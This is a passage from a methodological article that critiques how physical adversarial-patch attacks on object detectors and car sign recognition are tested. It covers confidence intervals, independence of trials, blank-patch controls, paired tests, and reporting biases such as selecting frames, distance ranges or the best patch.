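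Much of the rest may come from counting approaches instead of frames. When the team applied its formula for a car that remembers signs to the six academic models, the average success rate fell from 39.1% of frames to 12.6% of approaches. That is compatible with the two successes in 30 combinations on the cars, which would give an interval of 0.8% to 22% even if the combinations were independent.

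### Can a test use results that never vary?

Wang and colleagues argue that they cannot calculate statistical significance for a single combination, because all three of its drives had the same outcome and the variance is therefore zero. This is true of a one-sample t-test, which calculates:

t = (observed mean − hypothesised mean) / (s / √n)

Here, s is the standard deviation of the observations. If all three drives succeed, s is zero and the formula divides by zero.

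An exact binomial test avoids this problem because it calculates the probability of the result directly from the hypothesised rate. Three successes in three drives would occur 0.8% of the time if the true rate were 20%, and 12.5% of the time if it were 50%. The data are therefore strong evidence against a rate of 20% but only weak evidence against 50%, which is consistent with the exact interval of 29% to 100%. The team ran a binomial test and three other tests on the combined results, and could have used the binomial test for each combination too.

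The team also argues that no test is needed when every observation equals the hypothesised value, because the data then confirm the hypothesis. But three failures are compatible with many success rates besides zero. An attack that works on one drive in five would fail three times in a row about half the time.

Each drive gives the car many chances to detect the sign. For the successful stickers, this is some reason to think that a few more drives would be unlikely to change the result, since the car had to miss the sign throughout the approach on each of three drives. The reason is weaker for the failed stickers, because a car that remembers signs only has to detect the sign once for the attack to fail. A failed sticker might have hidden the sign for almost the whole approach, and a small change in light or distance might have made it succeed.

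Having only three drives also limits comparisons with a clean sign, which C2 detected on all three drives. Six drives can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so if the sticker had no effect, the chance that all three misses would fall in the sticker group is 1 in 20, or 5%. A two-sided test doubles this to 10%, so with three drives per group it cannot reach the usual 5% threshold even when the groups differ completely. Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their digital comparisons, which used three optimisation runs for each of two sets of ink colours.

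Wang and colleagues report that the 6.67% rate across all 90 drives is statistically significant, with p below 0.02 on all four tests. They do not state the null hypothesis, but it was probably a rate of 0%. With six successes in 90 drives, testing against 0% gives p = 0.013 on a t-test and 0.014 on a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which fits the reported threshold. Testing against 51.6% would have given a far smaller p-value.

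If the null was 0%, the result means little, because a single success disproves a rate of exactly zero. The p-value also depends on treating each drive as independent. If each of the 30 combinations counts once, the same t-test gives p = 0.16. A more informative null would have been the rate at which the cars miss clean signs. The cars missed none in 15 clean drives, but that still leaves an upper bound of 18% on the miss rate.

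These results still show that an academic attack can hide a stop sign from a production car. Two different stickers hid the sign on every attempt, and the same car detected the clean sign every time. The wide intervals matter mainly for the claim that such stickers are "highly reliable" and for claims about other cars.

### How far one vulnerable car generalises

The answer to how often these attacks work changes with the question. The table gives Clopper–Pearson intervals for four versions of it.

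| Question | Observed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| How often would one of the successful stickers hide the sign from C2 on similar drives? | 3 of 3 drives | 29% to 100% |
| What share of similar attack patterns would hide a stop sign from C2? | 2 of 6 patterns | 4% to 78% |
| What share of car models that read stop signs are vulnerable to at least one of these patterns? | 1 of 2 models | 1% to 99% |
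| What share of car models with sign recognition are vulnerable to at least one of these patterns? | 1 of 4 models | 1% to 81% |

The researchers tested cars they could borrow or rent, all from the 15 best-selling US brands, but the intervals for cars would be valid only if they had chosen the models at random. More drives past the same signs would narrow the first interval but would not change the last two.

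Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They added up the sales of five brands, four of which they tested, and divided by the estimated number of cars sold with sign recognition. Testing popular brands makes the sample more relevant. But the estimate assumes that one model represents every car its brand sells, and models may differ in their cameras and software. A brand's market share also doesn't reduce the uncertainty from testing only one of its models.

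The original FTE paper reported a successful attack on one unidentified car, in a single run. The exact interval for the success rate is therefore 2.5% to 100%. Wang and colleagues then tested FTE on four car models, never saw it succeed, and concluded that the original success did not generalise. Their four failures are good evidence against FTE working on nearly every car, but the upper bound on the share of vulnerable models is still 53%. If a quarter of car models were vulnerable, four models chosen at random would all resist the attack about a third of the time.

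### No successes in 21 pairs

Shrestha and colleagues reported a bound instead of a demonstration when their attack failed. They printed a decal meant to make a vehicle harder to detect from above, stuck it on two die-cast vehicles and took 24 pairs of photographs under three kinds of lighting. Each pair had one photograph with the decal and one without, taken seconds apart from the same pose. A pair was eligible only if the detector, RetinaNet, found the vehicle in the photograph without the decal.

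Because the vehicles were miniatures, the researchers used each vehicle's known length and its size in the photograph to calculate the equivalent altitude for a full-sized vehicle. In 21 pairs, this altitude fell within the 19 to 63 metres covered by their simulation. All 21 were eligible, and the attack failed in every one. The exact one-sided 95% upper bound on the attack's success rate is therefore 13.3%.

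The three remaining pairs were closer than the simulated range. Two were eligible, and the attack succeeded in one, lowering the detector's confidence from 0.570 to 0.356, below the 0.5 threshold. The researchers report this success and say they excluded the pair because of its altitude, not its outcome. The exclusion is defensible, because the simulated attack was also much stronger at low altitude and the bound applies only to the stated range. Counting all 23 eligible pairs, however, would give one success and an upper bound of about 19%.

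The 13.3% bound is calculated as if the 21 pairs were independent, but they came from seven poses. If the decal reflected light badly in one pose, it may have done so in several pairs. The bound rises quickly when larger units, such as poses, are counted instead of pairs.

| Independent unit | Successes | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of photographs | 0 of 21 | 13% |
| Pose | 0 of 7 | 35% |
| Model vehicle | 0 of 2 | 78% |

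The 35% figure assumes that the attack either succeeds in all three pairs from a pose or fails in all three. If outcomes within a pose were only partly correlated, with an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the full set of pairs would provide as much information as about 10.5 independent trials, and the bound would be 25%.

Shrestha and colleagues calculate the intervals for their simulated results by resampling vehicles, because "repeated views of one parked vehicle are not independent observations". For the photographs, they describe the seven poses as independent and use them as the unit of analysis for changes in the detector's confidence. But they use 21 as the sample size for the bound on the success rate, and do not give or discuss a bound for seven poses.

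The choice matters because the researchers compare the bound with a simulated success rate of 12.1% for views from almost directly overhead. They conclude that the photographs do not rule out this rate and that the sample is too small to show a gap between simulation and reality. If all 21 pairs were independent and the true rate were 12.1%, the chance of seeing no successes would be about 7%. Three more failures would have brought the bound below 12.1%, and the same reasoning would then have suggested a gap. Counting the seven poses as the sample instead raises the chance of no successes to about 41%, so the photographs are hardly evidence of a gap. The researchers are therefore right to be cautious, and more caution is needed than their 13.3% bound suggests.

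The source of the 12.1% is also unclear. It is not in any of the paper's tables, and the researchers say the success rates for all four detectors stayed between 0% and 11% at every viewing angle. For RetinaNet, the rate over all simulated views was 5.1%. At that rate, 21 independent pairs would all fail about a third of the time.

An interval can also mislead when it is computed over the correct units but there are only a few of them. In their analysis, the decal lowered RetinaNet's confidence by 0.024 on average, and a bootstrap over the seven poses gave a 95% interval of 0.001 to 0.067. An interval that excludes zero would normally suggest a real effect, but one pose had a reduction of 0.150, while the other six ranged from −0.0002 to 0.0113. Without that pose, the average falls to 0.003. The researchers therefore treat the result as an anomaly in one pose and do not claim an effect.

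The simulated results have a similar weakness because their 2,534 vehicle views show only three different vehicles. When the researchers resample three vehicles with replacement, one draw in nine contains the same vehicle three times. They point out that a 95% interval can therefore exclude zero only if the effect holds for each vehicle separately.

The photographs support only a narrow conclusion because Shrestha and colleagues took them indoors and on a driveway, with miniature vehicles. They ask readers not to cite the bound as evidence about full-sized vehicles outdoors.

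### Why a few failures are weak evidence of safety

A single success can show that an attack is possible, if the attack caused the error. Failures can only lower the plausible success rate, and they lower it slowly. An attack that works on 5% of drives will fail in all of three independent drives 86% of the time, and in all of ten 60% of the time. If 1,000 cars a day passed a sign carrying that attack, it would cause errors in about 50 of them. To bring the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate below 1%, a team would need 299 independent failures in a row.

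Repeating one attack is also weak evidence about similar attacks. If a team had tested C2's stop-sign recognition only with the two FTE signs, the attack would have failed on all six drives, and the team might have concluded that the car was safe. That would have been a mistake, because RP2 and SIB each had a version that worked every time, and more drives past the FTE signs would only have strengthened it. The choice of surrogate also mattered, since RP2 hid the sign from C2 on all three drives when built on Faster R-CNN but failed on all three when built on YOLO v5. An attacker can try many versions and needs only one that works, so a test of one or two versions will tend to make a system look safer than it is.

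A reproduced attack may also fail because the new team built it differently. None of the three original teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks from the papers and conversations with those teams. They checked the rebuilt versions using the original surrogates and distances. FTE reached 98.7% (98.8% in the original paper), RP2 reached 60.5% (63.5%), and SIB reached 84.5% (60.5%). Poor reproduction therefore probably doesn't explain the failures on cars, although a rebuilt attack with the same average might still transfer to cars differently.

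Failures are more convincing when their explanation has been tested. Wang and colleagues suggest that sign memory may be a major reason why the attacks failed. Their formula makes this plausible, but the results across the cars do not support it on their own. C1 was the only car without this memory, yet it detected the stop sign on all 18 of its attack drives. The attacks fooled only C2, which does have the memory. Other differences between the cars must have mattered too, and four models are too few to separate their effects from that of memory.

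## Clean runs and blank patches as controls

An attack success rate counts every error the model makes while the attack is in place. Some of these errors would occur without the attack, because the model also misses some untouched objects. Others occur because the attack covers part of the object, as any piece of paper would. Only the remaining errors come from the optimised pattern.

Two controls help to separate these causes. A clean control repeats the test with nothing attached and shows how often the model fails anyway. A plain control puts an unoptimised patch of the same size in the same place, so it also includes the effect of covering the object. Net success is the difference between the two rates:

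net success = attack success rate − control failure rate

Subtracting the clean rate gives the effect of attaching the patch at all. Subtracting the plain rate gives the effect of the pattern.

### What a white square did to the vase

Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero used both clean runs and blank patches as controls in their vase experiment. They scored patches by net success against the clean control. Their table leaves out one of the three optimised patches.

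| Condition | Frames in which YOLOv2 missed the vase | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 22.3% | 0 |
| White square | 46.4% | 0.241 |
| "Composite" patch | 75.9% | 0.536 |
| ImageNet patch optimised on objectness only | 35.8% | 0.135 |

The white square raised the miss rate by 24.1 percentage points, and the Composite pattern added another 29.5. A reader who saw only the 75.9% would credit the pattern with more than twice its effect.

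The patch in the last row was optimised to lower YOLOv2's objectness score, which estimates whether a box contains any object. It did worse than blank paper. Two scenes account for about three quarters of the gap, so the experiment is weak evidence that blank paper is better, but it provides no evidence that this pattern helped.

Covering an object can also make it easier to detect. With the vase 1 inch behind the sheet, YOLOv2 detected it in 18% of frames without a patch and in 99% with the white square. In the other scenes, the square lowered detection from 93% to 42%. The overall effect of 24.1 points averages these opposite results and describes neither well.

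### How much of the effect comes from covering

Covering affects some kinds of object much more than others. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) pasted patches onto objects in a standard image collection and measured average precision, a detection score from 0 to 100 that combines results over all thresholds. The table shows three of the 20 kinds of object.

| Object | No patch | Grey patch | Patch optimised to hide people |
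|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 77.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Person | 83.3 | 35.8 | 5.5 |
| Television | 75.4 | 61.8 | 12.4 |

The optimised patch caused a large drop in all three rows. For aeroplanes, a plain grey patch caused almost the same drop, while for televisions most of the drop came from the pattern.

In their simulated tests of aerial decals, Shrestha and colleagues compared every attack with a control of the same size. They tested detectors and segmentation models, which label every pixel in an image. These are the results for the decal they optimised with colours their printer could reproduce, with net values calculated before rounding.

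| Model | Type | Attack | Control | Net (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | Detector | 5.3% | 4.9% | 0.4 |
| YOLOv8n | Detector | 4.1% | 3.7% | 0.5 |
| RetinaNet | Detector | 5.1% | 3.4% | 1.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | Detector | 2.9% | 1.1% | 1.8 |
| SegFormer-B0 | Segmentation | 12.7% | 0.1% | 12.7 |
| CLIPSeg, prompt "a car" | Segmentation | 43.3% | 32.6% | 10.6 |
| DeepLabv3-R101 | Segmentation | 76.8% | 17.3% | 59.6 |

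With a second version of the decal included, raw success rates on the detectors ranged from 2.9% to 6.8%, and those for the controls ranged from 1.1% to 4.9%. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the presence of any object accounted for between half and nine tenths of the raw rate, though their own figures put the share for Faster R-CNN at just over a third. Even so, the detector results mostly measure the effect of sticking any marking on a vehicle. The decal's pattern clearly mattered for some of the segmentation models.

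### Which plain patch to use

The control in that table was an ordinary cargo marking, the design from which the optimisation started, not a blank patch. On SegFormer-B0, Shrestha and colleagues also tried a grey square of the same size, which succeeded in 8.2% of cases, compared with 0.1% for the marking. Subtracting the grey square's rate instead of the marking's would reduce the decal's net success from 12.7 percentage points to 4.5.

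Comparing the decal with the unoptimised marking shows what optimisation added to that particular design, while comparing it with the grey square shows whether it did more than cover the roof. An unoptimised design can also help the model, which makes an attack measured against it look more effective. On a box truck, the marking improved the overlap between the predicted and true vehicle areas by 0.153 on average, and the grey square improved it by 0.085.

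Random noise can also be a lenient control. In the digital tests by Wu and colleagues, a noise patch impaired detection less than a grey one on all eight detectors. A cautious team would try several plain patches and report all the results.

For their physical test, Wu and colleagues took 630 photographs of people holding posters at 15 locations. The controls included no poster, a white poster, a piece of a Seurat painting that resembled the best patch, and the best patch held upside down. The upside-down patch has the same colours, area and ink as the attack, yet it performed poorly. This is better evidence that the attack depends on its pattern than a comparison with white paper, because it rules out the explanation that any busy, colourful poster would have worked.

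An attack that aims for a particular wrong label needs a different control, a picture of the target object. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) used a picture of a toaster as the control for patches meant to make classifiers output "toaster". If the picture works as well as the optimised patch, the classifier has just recognised what is in the scene.

The attack and the control should also be in exactly the same position. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* does this by showing the patches on a screen, with a black screen and random noise as controls. Nobody has to move anything between tests, although a glowing screen may not behave like paper.

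### Which attempts belong in the denominator

If a model cannot find the untouched object, its failure under attack is little evidence about the attack. Shrestha and colleagues therefore count only eligible cases in their simulation too, so it is important to report how many there were. DeepLabv3-R101 had the largest net success, at nearly 60 points, but it had found only 678 of the 2,534 clean vehicles (27%), so this result is much narrower than the same figure for all of them would be.

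When no case is eligible, the success rate is undefined. This happened when Shrestha and colleagues tested CLIPSeg, which searches for whatever a text prompt describes, with the prompt "a vehicle seen from above". Reporting 0% would have made the model look immune when it had failed to find any vehicles. In their physical test, only 5 of the 24 clean photographs met the segmentation requirement, so they reported no physical success rate for that task.

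Counting only the cases where the detector succeeds on the clean object removes persistent errors but not random ones. At 1 inch under the halogen bulb, YOLOv2 detected the untouched vase in 182 of 500 frames, although nothing had moved. If a team took one clean frame in which the detector succeeded and then one attacked frame, even a patch with no effect would appear to succeed about 64% of the time. A blank patch scored on the same eligible cases has the same random failures, so subtracting its rate largely cancels them. A second clean photograph would also reveal the problem.

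Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, count only images in which the model still finds a person behind a grey patch of the same size, and calculate the share of those in which the optimised patch makes it fail. They argue that subtracting the grey patch's failure rate can understate an attack when that rate is high. If the grey patch hides the person in 80% of images, a perfect attack has a net success of 20 points but scores 100% on their measure.

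Their approach makes it harder to compare models, because each model has its own set of images. One model, for example, could still detect the person behind the grey patch in only 305 of 999 street photographs. The measure also ignores images in which the grey patch hides the person and the optimised patch does not. All of their patches were digital, so there was no random variation between photographs. A physical test would have this variation, and their measure would need a repeated grey-patch photograph to allow for it.

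### A worked example with 20 pairs

The 20 vase scenes allow a paired comparison of the Composite patch with the white square. In the table, the vase counts as missed in a scene if YOLOv2 missed it in more than half of the 500 frames.

| | Composite: missed | Composite: detected |
|---|---|---|
| White square: missed | 9 | 0 |
| White square: detected | 7 | 4 |

The Composite patch hid the vase in 16 of 20 scenes (80%) and the white square hid it in 9 (45%), a net success of 35 percentage points. Liang and colleagues' measure counts only the scenes in which the white square failed to hide the vase. The patch succeeded in 7 of those 11 scenes (64%).

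McNemar's test uses only the pairs that disagree. If the two patches were equally effective, each disagreement would be like a fair coin toss. With b disagreements in one direction and c in the other, the exact two-sided p-value is twice the chance of getting min(b, c) or fewer heads in b + c tosses, capped at 1. Here all seven disagreements favour the Composite patch, so p = 2 × (1/2)^7, or 1.6%. With fewer than six disagreements, the exact p-value cannot fall below 5%, however many pairs a team photographs.

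Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, argue that the exact test is too conservative. Its false alarm rate never exceeded 3.7% in their 9,595 scenarios, although the limit was 5%. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. Its false alarm rate also stayed below 5% in every scenario. For the vase, the mid-p value is 0.8%. Either version is reasonable if the team chooses it before seeing the results. *ARMOR++* uses the exact version for digital attacks.

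A p-value does not show the size of the effect, so the difference needs an interval. One method for small samples, the Bonett–Price interval, appears in *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*. For n pairs, the 95% interval is:

(b − c) / (n + 2) ± 1.96 / (n + 2) × √(b + c + 2 − (b − c)² / (n + 2))

With b = 7, c = 0 and n = 20, the interval runs from 9 to 55 points. The pattern may therefore have added very little to the effect of white paper, or it may have made the difference in more than half of all scenes.

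Readers need the full table to repeat this calculation. *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data* (Hirji and Fagerland, 2011) points out that medical studies often omit this information by reporting paired results as if they came from separate groups. The same rates of 80% and 45% could have come from 11 disagreements in one direction and four in the other, which would have given an exact p-value of 12%.

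The evidence for the vase result is also weaker than its p-value of 1.6% indicates, because the seven disagreements came from only five placements of the patches. Counting each placement once gives an exact p-value of 6.3%, or 3.1% with the mid-p version.

The choice of which scenes to count matters even more, because YOLOv2 usually detected the untouched vase in only 16 of the 20. Among those 16, the Composite patch hid the vase in 13 and the white square hid it in nine. The two patches gave different results in four scenes, for a net success of 25 percentage points and an exact p-value of 0.125. The evidence that the pattern did more than white paper therefore depends heavily on the 1-inch scenes, where the model usually missed the vase without any attack.

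The evidence that attaching the Composite patch had some effect is stronger. In 13 scenes, YOLOv2 detected the vase without a patch but missed it with the Composite patch, and in one scene the reverse happened (exact p = 0.002). This p-value is somewhat too low, because Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero filmed the untouched vase only in the central position and reused those frames for the other position. In every scene, they also filmed the untouched vase before any of the patches, so any drift in the lamp or camera would have looked like an effect of the patches. Filming in random order would prevent this.

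### When covering the object is enough

Subtracting the effect of a plain sticker can seem wrong, because an attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign has no reason to care whether a sticker works through its pattern or by covering the letters.

This objection is correct for claims about harm. A clean control is enough to show that a sticker makes a car miss a sign it would otherwise detect. The two stickers that hid a stop sign from a production car in tests by Wang and colleagues are dangerous whatever the mechanism. A plain sticker that worked equally well would be worse, because anyone could make one without a model or any optimisation.

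A blank-patch control is essential when researchers claim that their optimisation caused the errors, or that one method produces better patterns than another. It also matters when comparing models. Liang and colleagues note that a model that draws tight boxes around people loses more overlap when a patch covers the person's centre, while a model that draws loose boxes may still have enough overlap to pass. The raw success rate would then make the more precise model look worse.

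Claims about defences need the same control. Shrestha and colleagues warn that without it, a defence may get credit for countering a pattern when part of the effect came from the object's presence. Conversely, a filter that recognises optimised textures could perform well in a test without this control and still do nothing about a sheet of white paper.

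## Choosing which frames, distances and patches to report

A team running a physical test has several chances to choose which results to report after seeing them, and readers can't tell from the controls which results it left out.

| What the team selects | What readers learn | What they also need |
|---|---|---|
| The best frame | The model erred in this image | The number of frames and the share that succeeded |
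| The best range of distance or light | The success rate inside the range | The rates outside it, and when the team set the limits |
| The best of several printed patches | The winner's success rate | The number of patches tried and the score of each |
| The moment to stop | The result up to that moment | The rule for stopping and any earlier attempts |
| The runs to keep | The success rate among those runs | The number of discarded runs, their outcomes and the reasons |

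Social scientists call choices like these researcher degrees of freedom. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) showed that flexibility in collecting, analysing and reporting data greatly increases the rate of false positives, even when the nominal rate is 5%. Honest researchers can have this problem too. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) argue that it can arise even when researchers state their hypothesis in advance and run only one analysis, because different data might have led them to choose a different analysis. A team whose sticker fails in the last few metres may have a good reason to cut those frames, but it might have found an equally good reason to cut the distant frames if the sticker had failed there instead.

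### One good frame out of sixty

Suppose a sticker makes a detector miss a sign in 5% of frames, and a team films it for three seconds at 20 frames per second. If the 60 frames were independent, the chance of at least one miss would be:

1 − 0.95^60 = 95%

The team would almost certainly have a picture of the attack working, although the sticker fails 19 times out of 20. It might get a similar picture without the sticker, because a detector that misses the clean sign in 1% of independent frames has a 45% chance of missing it at least once in 60 frames.

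Real frames are correlated, so the attack gets fewer separate chances. Suppose it has a 5% chance of succeeding in each frame of a 60-frame clip. If the frames come in blocks of ten that always succeed or fail together, the attack has six chances, and the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^6, or 26%. If all 60 frames share one outcome, that probability is 5%. The expected share of successful frames is 5% however correlated the frames are.

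Correlation between frames therefore makes a successful frame less likely in any one clip, but it also makes successes come in streaks. If frames succeed or fail in blocks of ten, a team that finds one success can extract half a second of footage in which the attack never fails. Filming more clips also raises the chance of finding a success. Even if every clip succeeds or fails as a whole, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 independent clips succeeds.

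A fixed sampling rule, such as scoring every tenth frame, prevents a team from picking individual frames. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* goes further in its physical evaluation by averaging the detector's highest score in each extracted frame. A frame in which the patch fails therefore raises the average, making the patch look less effective.

### How the distance range changes the headline

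Wang and colleagues published a table of the success rates by distance that they used in their formula for cars that remember signs. Each rate is the share of frames in which a given attack hid the stop sign.

| Distance | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 5 to 10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 10 to 15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15 to 20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
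| 20 to 25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25 to 30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Average | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |

Six distance bands can form 21 unbroken ranges, and each would give an accurate success rate for the distances it covers. Depending on the range chosen, RP2's rate could be as low as 10.0% or as high as 100%, and FTE's could be as low as 3.1% or as high as 88.9%. Even if the range must span at least 15 metres, RP2's rate could be 25% (0 to 15 m) or 88% (15 to 30 m).

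The range also determines which attack looks best. From 0 to 10 metres, FTE leads with 73.0%, followed by SIB with 70.6% and RP2 with 25.9%. From 15 to 30 metres, FTE comes last with 41.8%.

According to Wang and colleagues, recent papers usually divide the approach into distance bands and call an attack effective if its success rate is high in most of them. If "high" means above 50%, RP2 meets the threshold in three of the six bands, so it would not count as effective. It would count if the measurement started at 5 metres instead of 0, because RP2 meets the threshold in three of the remaining five bands.

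A study can have good reasons to limit the range of distances it reports. A car travelling at 30 mph and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 13 metres to stop, plus the distance it covers before the brakes act. A team studying whether the car can still stop could therefore reasonably ignore the last 15 metres, which would raise RP2's rate to 88%. The team would have to apply the same rule to FTE, whose rate would fall. Ignoring those 15 metres would also raise the upper limit on how often RP2 can hide a sign from a car with sign memory, from 10% of approaches to 65.4%.

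Readers usually can't tell whether a team set such a limit before or after seeing the results, unless it registered its plan in advance. Publishing the rates outside the range at least lets them see how much the limit affects the results.

Eykholt and colleagues published enough detail about their test of a coffee mug to show how the choice of distances affects the success rate. They used shorter distances for the mug than for road signs because, they explained, it was smaller. Their sticker made the classifier Inception-v3 label the mug "cash machine" in 10 of 14 photographs, taken from 8 to 32 inches away. The attack succeeded in all eight photographs from 20 inches or closer, but in only two of the six from farther away. If the test had ended at 20 inches, the success rate could have been 100% instead of 71%.

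The mug's size does not determine the maximum test distance. Scaling the stop sign's 40-foot limit by the heights of the two objects gives about 71 inches for the mug, more than twice the distance tested. The same scaling gives about 12.6 feet for a microwave, which the group tested from up to 20 feet. The classifiers also differed, so scaling by height is only a rough guide, but it shows that a sensible reason for adjusting the range can still leave researchers with a wide choice of limits.

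Distance and angle can also interact. In physical tests by Yuan and Zhang, a printed patch succeeded in 45.26% of images overall. At angles of 45 degrees or more, it succeeded in 0.19% of images taken from less than 1 metre away and 66.89% from 1 to 3 metres. A claim that the patch works at steep angles would therefore be true only at some distances.

Yuan and Zhang used these photographs to check their computer-rendered scenes, then concentrated on near and medium distances, where the scenes matched the photographs best. The physical patch had succeeded in only 20% to 25% of images taken from 3 metres or more. They chose these distances after seeing the results, but the reason they gave was unrelated to the patch's success, and they published the success rates for the distances they set aside.

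Reporting results for each combination of distance and angle makes a favourable range easier to spot. *Adversarial Camera Patch* (2023) reports an 83.31% success rate over 2,624 outdoor images of road signs. The rate was 100% at a third of the combinations and lowest at 7 metres and 30 degrees, where it was 55.56%.

The overall rate also depends on how many attempts are made under each condition. If a team collected 300 RP2 frames between 25 and 30 metres and 100 in each of the other distance bands, the overall rate would rise from 56.8% to 67.6% with the same sticker. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) avoids this problem by running 20 experiments at each combination of distance and angle.

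The choice of lighting can also change the reported success rate. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, by Shrestha and colleagues, reports simulated tests in which one decal succeeded in 17.4% of eligible morning views but 10.8% of evening ones. Wang and colleagues used a light meter to keep their car tests between 25,000 and 30,000 lux (a measure of brightness), which made the tests comparable and let readers see which conditions the results cover.

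### The best of five patches

Suppose a team prints five patches that each work half the time and tests each one ten times. A single patch has a 5.5% chance of scoring 8 or better. The chance that at least one of the five does so is:

1 − (1 − 0.0547)^5 = 24.5%

On average, the best of the five will score 6.8 out of 10. A paper that reports only that result will therefore overstate its success rate by about 18 percentage points, even though the team carried out every run and scored it correctly.

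Retesting the winner on fresh runs removes this bias, because the luck that helped it win doesn't carry over. Its expected score in ten new runs is 5, and its chance of scoring 8 or better is again 5.5%. The team has to report the new result separately, because combining it with the original ten runs would give an expected rate of 59%. If the new result is disappointing and the team switches to another patch, that patch needs fresh runs too.

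The new runs should also vary the conditions that could have helped the winner. If it won because the sun was out during its ten runs, ten more on the same afternoon may repeat the advantage. BITSS's *False-positive psychology*, a summary of the paper by Simmons and colleagues, similarly recommends that reviewers require an exact replication when the reasons for a study's choices are not compelling.

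The bias is smaller when the patches truly differ in effectiveness. Of the six patterns that Wang and colleagues tested on C2's stop-sign recognition, two succeeded on all three drives and four failed on all three. If each pattern had an independent one-in-three chance of success on every drive, the probability that no pattern would have mixed results would be 0.14%. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the two successful patterns, although each pattern's drives may have shared conditions that helped or hurt it.

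Large digital tests also reduce the bias. *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* (2023) describes training for 40 epochs (passes through the training data) at each setting and keeping the best-performing patch, with attack success measured on 1,000 images. If 40 patches all had a true success rate of 50% and their scores were independent, picking the best of them on 1,000 images would inflate the rate by about 3 points. Picking the best of five such patches with ten runs each would inflate it by about 18 points. Physical teams therefore need a retest more, although each of their runs takes more effort.

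Repeating the optimisation can also change conclusions. Shrestha and colleagues compared patches limited to colours their printer could reproduce with patches that used a wider set. After one optimisation run each, the printable colours seemed better on all six segmentation models with a fixed list of labels. After the researchers repeated both optimisations twice with different random seeds, the printable colours were clearly better on three models, the results overlapped on two, and the average slightly favoured the wider set on the sixth. The researchers narrowed their claim accordingly.

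### Stopping early and dropping runs

A team can also select results by deciding when to stop testing. Suppose a sticker works on half of all drives, and the team keeps driving until it gets three successes in a row. It has a 51% chance of getting them within ten drives, compared with 12.5% if it had planned exactly three. If the paper leaves out the earlier drives, it will report 3 of 3, the same result as a planned three-drive test in which every drive succeeded.

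Counting every drive does not fully remove the bias. If a sticker works 20% of the time and the team always stops after the first success, the average reported rate will be about 40%. One test in five will end after a single drive with a rate of 100%, and these tests raise the average more than the tests that end at 1 of 8 or 1 of 12 lower it. Fixing the number of drives in advance avoids this. A team that can't do this should state its stopping rule so that readers can allow for it.

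Dropping failed runs raises the success rate. If a sticker works on 10 of 20 drives and the team discards six failures because of glare, the rate rises from 50% to 71%. Glare may be a good reason to discard a drive, but it probably affected some of the successful drives too. If it affected four of them, discarding every drive with glare would leave six successes in ten, or 60%. Ideally, someone who does not know the outcomes should decide which drives to discard.

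An exclusion rule can also make an attack look less effective. Shrestha and colleagues excluded their only physical success because of its altitude.

Rerunning a failed attack is legitimate when there is independent evidence that something went wrong. One of Shrestha and colleagues' digital attacks succeeded in only 0.5% of cases against a model called UPerNet-Swin-T. The loss, which the optimisation was meant to reduce, had risen by 8%, so the low success rate was not good evidence that the model was immune. The researchers changed the method and repeated the attack on both this model and the one they were comparing it with, UPerNet-ConvNeXt-T, which kept the comparison fair. Net success rose from 0.2 to 5.6 percentage points on the first model and from 11.5 to 15.2 on the second.

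### Smaller decisions that depend on the data

Even minor choices can be a form of selection if they are made after seeing the data. Gelman (2014), in *questions about too good to be true*, writes of a psychology study that the data could have influenced which cases the researchers excluded and which comparisons they made, whether or not they were "mining the data". Three physical attack papers from 2026 describe choices of this kind.

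*AdvSerial* averages its indoor and outdoor results, after a preliminary analysis showed no significant difference in success rate. With few trials, however, a large difference can easily fail to reach significance. If an attack succeeded in 18 of 20 indoor runs and 14 of 20 outdoor runs, an exact test would give p = 0.24, and the 80% average would hide the gap between 90% indoors and 70% outdoors. Reporting both rates alongside the average would avoid this problem.

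The choice of measure can also depend on the data. *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates* (2026) tests one pattern meant to make a number plate unreadable and another meant to make it read as a different plate. For the first, the paper reports the percentage reduction in correct readings instead of the share of misread plates, because the system often failed even without the pattern. This reason is sensible, and the choice is less likely to favour the attack because it is based on the control images. But the measures can differ widely. If correct readings fell from 40% of images to 10%, the reduction would be 75%, the difference 30 percentage points, and the failure rate on attacked images 90%.

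A team can also decide what counts as success. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) reports a physical pilot that tested a patch on a bottle under four conditions.

| Condition | Detector's top prediction (confidence) | Outcome in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Original bottle, front view | Chair (0.59) | Misclassified |
| Original bottle, tilted view | TV monitor (0.35) | Misclassified |
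| New bottle 1 | Bottle (0.41) | Wrong box, low confidence |
| New bottle 2 | Bottle (0.81) | Wrong box |

The attack succeeded in all four conditions if any of these outcomes counts as success, in two if the label must be wrong, and in one if the wrong label must also have a confidence of at least 0.5. Both wrong labels came from the original bottle, so under the two stricter definitions, there is no evidence that the patch works on new bottles. The paper calls the test a pilot, and readers can make these distinctions because it lists every outcome.

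### What an attacker can choose

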